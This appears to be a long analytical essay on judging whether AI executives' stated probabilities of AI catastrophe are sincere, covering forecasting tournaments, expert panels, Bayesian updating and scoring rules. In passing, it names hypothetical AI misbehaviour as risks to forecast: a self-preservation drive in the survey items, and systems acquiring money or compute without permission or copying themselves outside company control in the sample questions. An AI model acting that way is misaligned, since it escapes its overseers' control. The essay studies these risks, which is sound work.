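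The timing of Amodei's figures also doesn't fit the narrower charge very well. He gave his range of 10% to 25% in 2023, about three years before the planned share sale. If he had chosen a high number to excite investors, he would have had the most reason to repeat it in September 2026, but he dropped it that month. He was still warning loudly about AI then, though, and a company can profit from a frightening reputation without stating a percentage.

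### Coxon's claim about public and private statements

Jacob Coxon made nearly the opposite accusation when he resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

His own statement cost him more than most. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his post accused that company too. Giving up money is good evidence that his fears were sincere, but it doesn't show that he judged other people's beliefs correctly.

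Coxon named no executive. He told reporters he had heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" at Anthropic, but International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him attributing them only to colleagues. Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed him publicly, but in the remarks Nolan quotes, neither says that executives tone down their views for the press. According to Gizmodo, Coxon acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. If their beliefs were already public, any gap between their public and private statements must be fairly small.

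Other evidence suggests that working for an AI company does restrict what people say. Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. But people can have reasons for restraint other than protecting sales. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei said he wanted to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about AI's risks in a quasi-religious way. An executive who shares that aim might choose calm words on television and still give his real probability.

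Coxon's memory of frightened conversations can't settle the matter, because tone reveals little about a person's probability. A proper test would compare a person's public and private probabilities for the same event and deadline, given within a few weeks of each other. The private figures could come from internal messages, notes of board meetings, testimony under oath, or a confidential survey that staff answered before anyone planned to publish it. Private figures that were usually higher would support Coxon, while usually lower ones would support Bremmer's charge of strategic exaggeration. If the public and private figures were about the same, the executives were probably giving their real estimates in public and softening only their tone.

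A difference between one executive's public and private figures would prove little, since an honest person's estimate can change with mood. But if ten executives each gave a higher figure in private than in public, mood alone would be a poor explanation. If each were equally likely to give a higher or lower figure in private, all ten would give a higher one only about once in a thousand times. The ten would have to be a fair sample, because a worried employee who leaks messages will naturally pick the most alarming ones.

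## Whether the figures need to be good estimates

An executive's probability of catastrophe may be worthless as a forecast even if he believes it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most detailed case that all such figures are worthless as forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments shouldn't base laws on these figures, because nobody can justify them to a person who doubts them. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, and that a figure for AI deserves the same treatment. They largely accept that a probability can make sense for an event that happens only once, but argue that nobody has anything to base one on in this case.

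### Three possible grounds

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade a skeptic that a probability is right: past cases, a reliable model, or the forecaster's good judgment.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. The choice of class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate. Someone forecasting a Greek exit from the euro, which no country had left, could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. People have compared extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

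A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rate of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* adds that such data lead people to agree even if they started with very different estimates, whereas their estimates of an unprecedented AI catastrophe may never converge. So two honest executives could disagree about AI for years, and a gap between their figures isn't evidence that either is lying.

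People who model the risk from AI have to guess the inputs. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by AI out of human control, and stressed that the probabilities behind it were uncertain by several factors of ten. Growiec and Prettner's four-step formula multiplies four probabilities that also have to be guessed.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 3%, while the median for people with excellent records on other questions was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. They also doubt that a good record on other questions counts for much. Predicting elections correctly for 20 years doesn't make someone an authority on an event with no precedent.

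Track records are an especially poor way to tell who can judge very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If they forecast different events, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. With another common scoring formula, it would take about a trillion. If they forecast the same events, luck would affect both alike and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but few people will ever make that many.

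### Borrowed authority and group loyalty

After Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026, other critics complained about how such numbers sound to the public. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign." She writes that a rain forecast is based on physics and a long history of measurements, while a famous AI expert's p(doom) is backed only by his reputation. Gold (2026), a software engineer, similarly argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that journalists who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Gold wants people at AI companies to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the percentages.

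Both critics are right that a bare percentage can mislead listeners about the evidence behind it, but several speakers have warned their listeners about this. Hubinger wrote "I personally think" before his number. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." These warnings tend to get lost when other people repeat the figures. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's deadline correctly as "within the next decade" but a few lines later changes it to 2030, about six years too early.

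King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, is worried about AI but wants people to drop the term because it is ambiguous. He also thinks that listeners who find both the claim about doom and the percentage strange will reject the two together. He would rather people got used to probabilities on harmless subjects, for instance by telling a friend there is a 60% chance they'll come to the party.

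King's third complaint, which has more to do with sincerity, is that many people use a high p(doom) to show that they belong to the group that worries about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have the same impression. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* imagines AI researchers introducing themselves as "an under 10% guy" or "a 50+ guy", and supposes that some must have picked 27% "just to be cheeky". If someone does this, his number reflects which group he wants to please, and may not reflect what he expects to happen at all. Nobody has measured how common this is, though, and King calls his post "complete speculation", informed by arguments on Twitter.

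### Why people defend the numbers

People who defend subjective probabilities reply that every decision under uncertainty relies on some probability, even if nobody states it. Suppose a company can delay a new model by a year at a cost of $10 billion, and its chief executive considers a catastrophe as bad as losing $1 trillion. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If he weighs nothing else and releases the model on time, he has acted as if the delay would lower the chance by less than that, even if he insists that nobody can know.

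His decision doesn't reveal his p(doom), however, so listeners who want to know it have to ask him. He might put the total risk at 25% and still release the model because he thinks a rival would release a similar one within weeks.

Narayanan and Kapoor make some claims about probability themselves. In their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that they "have not tried to quantify probabilities", but also that they describe what they see as the median outcome. A median is a claim about probability, since it puts equal chances on either side. In the 2024 essay they also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. Englander, a reader who commented on the essay, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the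 risk is negligible. Englander would accept those, but asks that they also help if the risk is high.

Defenders also argue that disagreements are easier to see in numbers than in words. Narayanan and Kapoor unintentionally give a good example. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. They write that this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit for optimism at roughly 0.015%. They tell the story to show that people don't understand such numbers, but if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, they might have thought she agreed with them.

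A rough number is enough for many decisions. *Cutting AI Safety down to size* argues that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe justifies trying to pause AI, and that differences above that level generally don't change what anyone should do. On this view, whether an executive puts the risk at 1% or 10% matters much more than whether he puts it at 10% or 20%.

Davila Montenegro (2026), a physicist, takes a middle position in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*. He thinks researchers can study the risk without past cases by examining how a disaster might happen and testing the parts they can test. But he wants forecasters to state their assumptions and say which observations would change their forecasts. Listeners could later check whether the forecasters revised them as they said they would.

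### A poor estimate can be an honest answer

Someone can sincerely believe a figure that is far off, like the man with the flooding cellar. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether other people have good reason to adopt an executive's figure, while testing his sincerity means finding out whether he believes it. They limit their objection to public policy, and write that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers. Gold, too, accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare their beliefs and revise them when new information arrives. Someone testing an executive's sincerity would likewise compare his public statements and check whether he revises them in response to new information.

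The critics don't necessarily think the fear is fake. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but then says that many people in Silicon Valley "earnestly believe" AI could harm humanity. Narayanan's tone is calmer than his essay's title suggests. Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, quotes him as calling threats to humanity's existence one of several "valid things to worry about."

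### Speakers without a settled belief

The distinction between a bad estimate and a dishonest one depends on the speaker having a belief to report, and some speakers may not have one. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area for their views on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. An executive who has never thought seriously about extinction could likewise produce a percentage because a reporter asked for one.

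An executive who made up a number on the spot would be neither lying nor reporting a belief. Shendruk calls p(doom) "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar has to know what he believes in order to hide it. This executive would be hiding nothing, but listeners who treated his number as a belief would still be wrong about him.

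A made-up number is likely to depend on how the question is asked. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. In September 2026 almost every interviewer had Hubinger's 10% in mind, and some suggested it to their guests. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable", but he might have said the same about 5% or 20% if the interviewer had started with that figure.

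Being very unsure is different from having no belief. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a person's true belief about AI risk tends to be a wide range, which he could honestly summarize in more than one way. Suppose an executive finds three accounts of the future equally plausible, and they imply risks of 1%, 2% and 30%. The average is 11% and the median is 2%. He could give either figure without lying, but both come from definite opinions that he could explain if asked.

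People may also give an extreme number more to express an attitude than to estimate a probability. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcast host Liron Shapira reports on his debate with Prakash Narayanan, who defends the AI industry (and is not the Princeton professor). Narayanan put p(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero", but he also gave a 5% chance that by then people will have discarded every human body and moved to silicon. The two figures could be consistent if he thinks humans would survive as software, but he would also have to be certain that no such transfer could go wrong and kill everyone. He more likely said zero to show how firmly he rejects the idea of AI doom.

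### Whether opinions about AI fit together

If a speaker has a settled belief about the risk, it should fit their other opinions about AI. Someone who expects AI systems to resist control should worry more than someone who expects to be able to switch them off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some evidence that experts' opinions fit together in this way.

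Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field found two clusters of answers that tended to go together. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

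| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The clusters are looser than their names suggest. Overall, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A person can consistently think that others exaggerate a danger and that it still deserves attention.

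The safety researchers stand out most, but there were very few of them, probably seven, since their averages are all multiples of one seventh. Most of them came from a single fellowship program. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

Field also tested whether reading an article would change participants' opinions. He gave each participant one of four articles, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, and then asked for the same ratings again. The answers barely changed. This is a small sign that the participants had real opinions, since people who were making them up might have been easier to sway. But they gave both sets of answers in one sitting and probably remembered their first ones.

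Despite the paper's title, Field didn't ask respondents for a probability, so his survey can't show whether a person who says 25% holds different opinions about control from one who says 1%. A follow-up survey could collect both the probabilities and the opinions, and interviewers can already ask executives about both. If an executive puts the chance of an AI takeover at 25% and then assures customers that his company can always switch its models off, he should explain how he reconciles the two claims.

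## Repeated questions with defined events and deadlines

A reporter who asks an executive in 2026 and again in 2028 about AI "going wrong" can't be sure that both answers concern the same thing. Forecasting researchers avoid this by operationalizing the question. They define the event, set a deadline, and fix a rule for the question's resolution, which is the later decision about whether the event happened. They can then ask the same person the question at regular intervals, in identical words, to get a forecast series that shows when the answer changed and by how much.

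### From a worry to a question

If an executive says he is afraid that AI will soon do something terrible, an interviewer has to settle five things to turn that fear into a question with a clear answer.

| Part | What the executive said | What the interviewer could write |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI does something | The actions or errors of an AI system directly cause a single disaster |
| Threshold | "Terrible" | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
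| Deadline | "Soon" | By 31 December 2028 |
| Condition | Nothing | None, so the answer covers every course events might take |
| Resolution source | Nothing | An official investigation or, if there isn't one, a majority of three judges chosen in advance |

The threshold comes from a question asked in the spring of 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people predict the future. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause such an event by the end of 2050.

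Even a fear that seems abstract, such as people losing control of their own affairs to machines, can be turned into a question with a defined event and deadline. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) includes a question that resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do at least one of several things. These include freezing assets affecting at least 1% of the population for more than a year, stopping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election, and restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. An executive who says he fears a loss of control could give his probability of a "yes", and everyone would know what he meant.

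A strict rule sometimes leads to a decision that looks pedantic. In the same 2026 survey, the institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models, though many people would call it a government restricting AI.

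Without such a rule, a forecaster who said 90% and another who said 10% could both have claimed to be right. Careful drafting doesn't always prevent misunderstandings, though. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they dropped a question about the use of AI in school lessons because so many people misread it.

### Asking again in the same words

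The answer format must also stay the same. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that in one of the institute's surveys of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised his colleagues too, but that it probably affected experts less. An interviewer who asks an executive for a percentage one year and odds the next could therefore accidentally cause a large change in the executive's estimate.

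Even answers to an identically worded question can mislead listeners if the deadline is a fixed date. Suppose an executive says at the end of 2026 that there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2040, and that he thinks the risk is the same every year. At the end of 2033, halfway through the period, he should say about 11%, although he is as worried as before. Someone who saw only the two figures might think he had learned something reassuring.

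The interviewer could instead ask each time about the next 14 years. An executive whose worry stayed the same would keep saying 20%, but each answer would cover a different period, so a later answer would not be a revision of an earlier one. The interviewer could easily ask both versions of the question.

### The 2022 tournament

In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked a large group precise questions about extinction. About half of the participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests about world politics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports 170 participants and 59 questions.

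Everyone first made forecasts alone. Then superforecasters discussed the questions online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. In the third stage the institute put superforecasters and experts into mixed teams, and in the fourth it showed each team another team's reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and could earn money by persuading others.

The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

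Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the organizers' plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to reach a consensus. But the institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one said he had waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they came. He described his teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. He suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more inclined to believe in extinction.

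Vague wording can't explain why the groups disagreed, because everyone answered the same questions. The tournament also makes an executive's unchanged figure less suspicious. Experts and superforecasters argued for four months, with money at stake, and hardly changed their forecasts, so an executive who has heard every argument about AI and still says 20% may simply be behaving like other people.

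### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament ended in October 2022, so it couldn't record what its participants thought after ChatGPT appeared a month later. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people every month and will run for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues explain that a single survey can't show how anyone's opinion changes.

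By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions, and experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accurate forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

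The Forecasting Research Institute's ninth survey, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, covered the dangers of AI. The tenth followed the same year, covered the benefits, and is the subject of *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. In the ninth, the institute used the same threshold for a catastrophe as in the tournament, but asked for probabilities in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

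| AI directly causes a catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Listeners would learn far more from an executive who gave these six numbers than from one who said "somewhere between 2% and 10%". They would know he thinks rapid progress makes a catastrophe this century five times as likely and expects most of the danger to come after 2030.

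The median expert also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 20% in the tournament four years earlier. The lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the institute asked different people and in 2022 didn't ask them to assume anything about the speed of progress.

LEAP produced its first real series in its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, which repeated a question from the summer of 2025. The question was how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

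The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But about 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level, over nine months in which everyone could follow the same news. Judging executives' sincerity by whether their estimates move with the average would therefore mean wrongly suspecting many honest people. The institute hasn't yet published a repeat of the catastrophe questions, so nobody knows whether answers about mass death are as steady.

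Murphy and colleagues report that 20 of the 76 industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. But employees of leading AI companies were harder to recruit than other people. They made up 18% of the experts the institute originally aimed to survey and 8% of those who answered the first survey.

The published description of the panel gives the experts' employers and academic records but not their names or ranks, so it doesn't show whether any head of an AI company takes part. The institute almost certainly invited some of them, because it invited everyone on *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI for 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 list included Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk. Twelve people from the lists joined. Even if one of these four did, the institute reports results for groups, so his answers can't be used to check what he says on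 television.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares AI company employees with four other groups. It might show that employees as a whole are more optimistic than economists, but it would not show whether a particular chief executive is sincere.

LEAP also shows how easily a well-defined question can measure the wrong thing. Because nobody can directly observe whether progress has been "rapid", the institute asked panelists to predict how the panel would describe the situation in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that this isn't the same as asking how likely rapid progress is. A panelist might think there is only a 5% chance of rapid progress, but expect 20% of the others to wrongly say it has happened. She would honestly answer 20%, and a reader could mistake that for her own probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its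 wording after the criticism, but said its main findings were unaffected.

### Early indicators

The answer to a question about 2100 will not be known for decades. Researchers have therefore looked for early indicators, near-term events that should change a person's long-term forecast when they happen or fail to happen.

LEAP's short-term questions can work this way. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 33% on a very hard programming test by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader commented that 33% meant solving five of fifteen problems, so the leap was smaller than it seemed.

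A surprise like this should still affect a forecaster's view of the distant future. Suppose she accepts the median expert's figures for 2100, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and for simplicity ignores anything in between. If she thought there was a 30% chance of rapid progress, her overall risk estimate was 4.4%. If she raises that chance to 50% after seeing the test result, her estimate should rise to 6%.

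The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 study of which early events would bring people who disagree about AI closer together. The study had 22 participants. The concerned participants, all experts, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. For weeks they discussed their reasons and searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds as much as possible.

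One of the best questions was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups. They were much closer about the very long term. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some skeptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years. So part of the dispute was about when a disaster might happen.

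McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person for their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events that would significantly change it. An event qualified only if the person thought it was at least 10% likely, sometimes on the assumption that an earlier event had already occurred. The researchers call the result a conditional tree because each event branches into what the person would believe if it happened and if it didn't.

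The researchers used the interviews to write 75 questions, which they gave to eight superforecasters. They then ranked the questions by how much each answer was expected to change a superforecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The most informative question of all was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and governments would fail to respond effectively. Even that question scored only about 6% of the maximum, so no single event they thought of would come close to settling how large the risk of extinction is.

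Eight people is a very small sample, and they had to make many difficult judgments quickly. Still, the study suggests that skeptics and worried experts watch for different things. The superforecasters cared most about visible harm, while the experts also gave a lot of weight to whether anyone had aligned a powerful system. An executive's choice of indicator would therefore reveal something about both why he is worried and how much.

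### One update, step by step

Bayes's rule shows how far an indicator should move a forecast. Suppose an executive puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. His indicator, simplified from one of McCaslin and colleagues' questions, is that by the end of 2030 an AI system gathers money or computing power without permission and its developer has to spend more than $5 million to shut it down.

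He must first say how likely the event is in each kind of future. In this invented example, he thinks the chance is 30% if the world is heading for a catastrophe and 10% if it isn't. The event is three times as likely in the first case, so it should triple his odds. A probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would become odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%.

If 2030 ends without such an event, he should become slightly less worried. The chance of a decade without one is 70% in the first case and 90% in the second, so he multiplies his odds by 70/90, which lowers his probability to about 16%.

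| By the end of 2030 | Chance he gives it today | His probability of catastrophe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 14% | 43% |
| The event doesn't happen | 86% | 16% |

The two later figures average 20% when weighted by their chances, as they should. His estimate would move up or down by about 6.4 percentage points on average. An event that would raise it to 80%, but that he considered only 0.5% likely, would move it by an average of just 0.6 points. Researchers therefore prefer indicators that have a fair chance of happening.

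If he publishes this table in 2027, listeners can check him against it whatever happens. People will probably remember to ask after a frightening incident, but they should also ask after a quiet period. An executive who raises his figure after every bad event and never lowers it when nothing happens isn't following the rule he gave.

The same arithmetic helps explain why the skeptics and the concerned found it so hard to agree. If someone who starts at 0.12% also triples his odds after the event, he reaches only 0.36%. Both would have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 points to more than 42.

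Nobody yet knows whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this once their questions begin to resolve in 2030. Members of the public can make similar commitments on the forecasting website Metaculus, where *Conditional Trees* (2024) asks for the probability of extinction by AI before 2100, the probabilities of four indicator events, and the probability of extinction if each event does or doesn't happen. It stays open until 2100.

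### Proposals to question executives

Nobody appears to have asked the heads of AI companies the same set of such questions at regular intervals, though several people and organizations have done part of this.

Journalists have asked executives for percentages more often than anyone else has, but each writes their own question. Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom), and a year later Anderson Cooper asked him about the death of all humans. Zanny Minton Beddoes came closest to repeating an earlier question when she read Musk his old figure and asked whether it was still his estimate. No news organization seems to have adopted a standard wording, though doing so would take almost no effort.

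In 2022, after Elon Musk had predicted AGI by 2029, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't happen and listed five tests, such as whether an AI could work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk didn't accept. The bet covered what AI would be able to do and didn't address how dangerous it would be.

Legislators can demand written answers, but they have mostly asked about conduct. In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman with questions about OpenAI's safety work, including whether it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. They didn't ask how likely he thought a catastrophe was. The best-known open letters haven't asked for probabilities either. One from March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and one from current and former AI company employees in June 2024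 called for protection for people who raise concerns.

Scorecards usually grade what companies do or what people have already chosen to say. The AI Prophecy Index, a website, tracks predictions by well-known people in AI and gives a verdict on each. The verdicts are partly AI-generated, and the site advises readers to check the original source. One statement it assesses is that letting current models act on their own is riskier than training larger ones. This statement has no threshold or deadline, so almost any verdict on it would be open to dispute.

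Other researchers have supplied questions without aiming them at executives. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) is a long list covering subjects such as corporate governance, militarization and general warning signs, and recommends sharing it with forecasters and researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute bases some of LEAP's questions on the public claims of leading figures in AI. It has also compared the panel's answers with what company leaders have said elsewhere, and found that the median expert expected much slower progress than the leaders did. Hundreds of people can therefore be asked a precise question based on an executive's prediction without the executive having to answer it.

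Anyone who starts such a scheme will have to decide whether to keep questioning the same person or to question whoever holds the job. Sincerity concerns one person's beliefs, so a new series begins when a company replaces its chief executive. The former chief executive could keep answering the questions, and might speak more freely.

### Six sample questions for a chief executive

The following questions are illustrative, and no executive has answered them. An interviewer could ask them in January 2027 and repeat them word for word every six months. "Catastrophe" means that AI directly kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

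1. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2028, the actions or errors of an AI system directly cause a single event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage?
2. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2028, one of your own company's AI systems copies itself to computers outside the company's control and runs there for at least seven days without permission?
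3. Suppose that by 31 December 2028 the United States and China have signed a binding agreement that limits the computing power used to train AI models and allows inspections. What is the probability of a catastrophe by 31 December 2040?
4. Suppose that they haven't signed such an agreement by that date. What is the probability of a catastrophe by 31 December 2040?
5. Taking all possibilities together, what is the probability of a catastrophe by 31 December 2040?
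6. Of the events that you think are at least 10% likely by 31 December 2028, which would change your answer to question 5 the most? How likely is it, and what would your answer be if it happened and if it didn't?

Three judges, chosen before the first interview, would decide whether the events in questions 1 and 2 had happened. A company might not want to reveal that one of its systems had escaped, so for question 2 the judges would need a report from a regulator or an outside evaluator. Only one of the suppositions in questions 3 and 4 can come true, and the interviewer would drop the other question in January 2029.

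An executive's answers must be consistent with each other. If he says 4% with an agreement and 20% without one, his answer to question 5 must lie between those figures. If that answer is 16%, he must think there is a 25% chance of an agreement, the kind of figure Amodei left out when he described his two paths to CNN. If he then answers question 6 by saying that a certain event is 30% likely and would raise his 16% to 30%, his figure if it doesn't happen must be 10%. An executive who made up his numbers on the spot would probably get this wrong, but so might an honest one who was bad at arithmetic, so the interviewer should let him correct any inconsistency.

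The definition of catastrophe leaves out a permanent dictatorship and an AI takeover in which few people die. A chief executive who mainly fears those outcomes could honestly give a very low probability in answer to question 5. He should be free to explain this and to add a separate probability for the outcome he fears, as long as he keeps the same definition of it in every later interview.

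## Rewarding truthful answers about an event nobody could score

An executive could answer the same precise question every six months and lie every time. However well the question is worded, his answer is weak evidence of what he believes if he loses nothing by lying. Organizers of forecasting contests address this by scoring forecasts against what happens and paying people by a formula that makes honesty the best strategy. This works for rain and elections, but forecasts of human extinction need a substitute because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

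### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known formula in 1950, to grade weather forecasts. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is the squared difference between that number and his stated probability, so lower scores are better.

If he believes the probability is p and reports r, his expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

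He can't change the first term on the right, which reflects how uncertain he is. The second is zero if he reports what he believes and grows as his report moves away from that in either direction. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects his best score from an honest answer. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, the rule would not be proper, and someone who believed 25% would do best by saying 0%.

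The table shows what happens if an executive believes 25% and shades his answer down to 10%.

| | He says 25% | He says 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty if the event happens | 0.5625 | 0.81 |
| Penalty if it doesn't | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| Expected penalty, given his belief | 0.1875 | 0.21 |

Shading adds 0.0225 to his expected penalty. If he has to pay the organizer $1 million times the penalty, shading costs him $22,500 on average. The cost is much smaller for small probabilities. Someone who believes 2% and says 0.1% loses only $361 on average.

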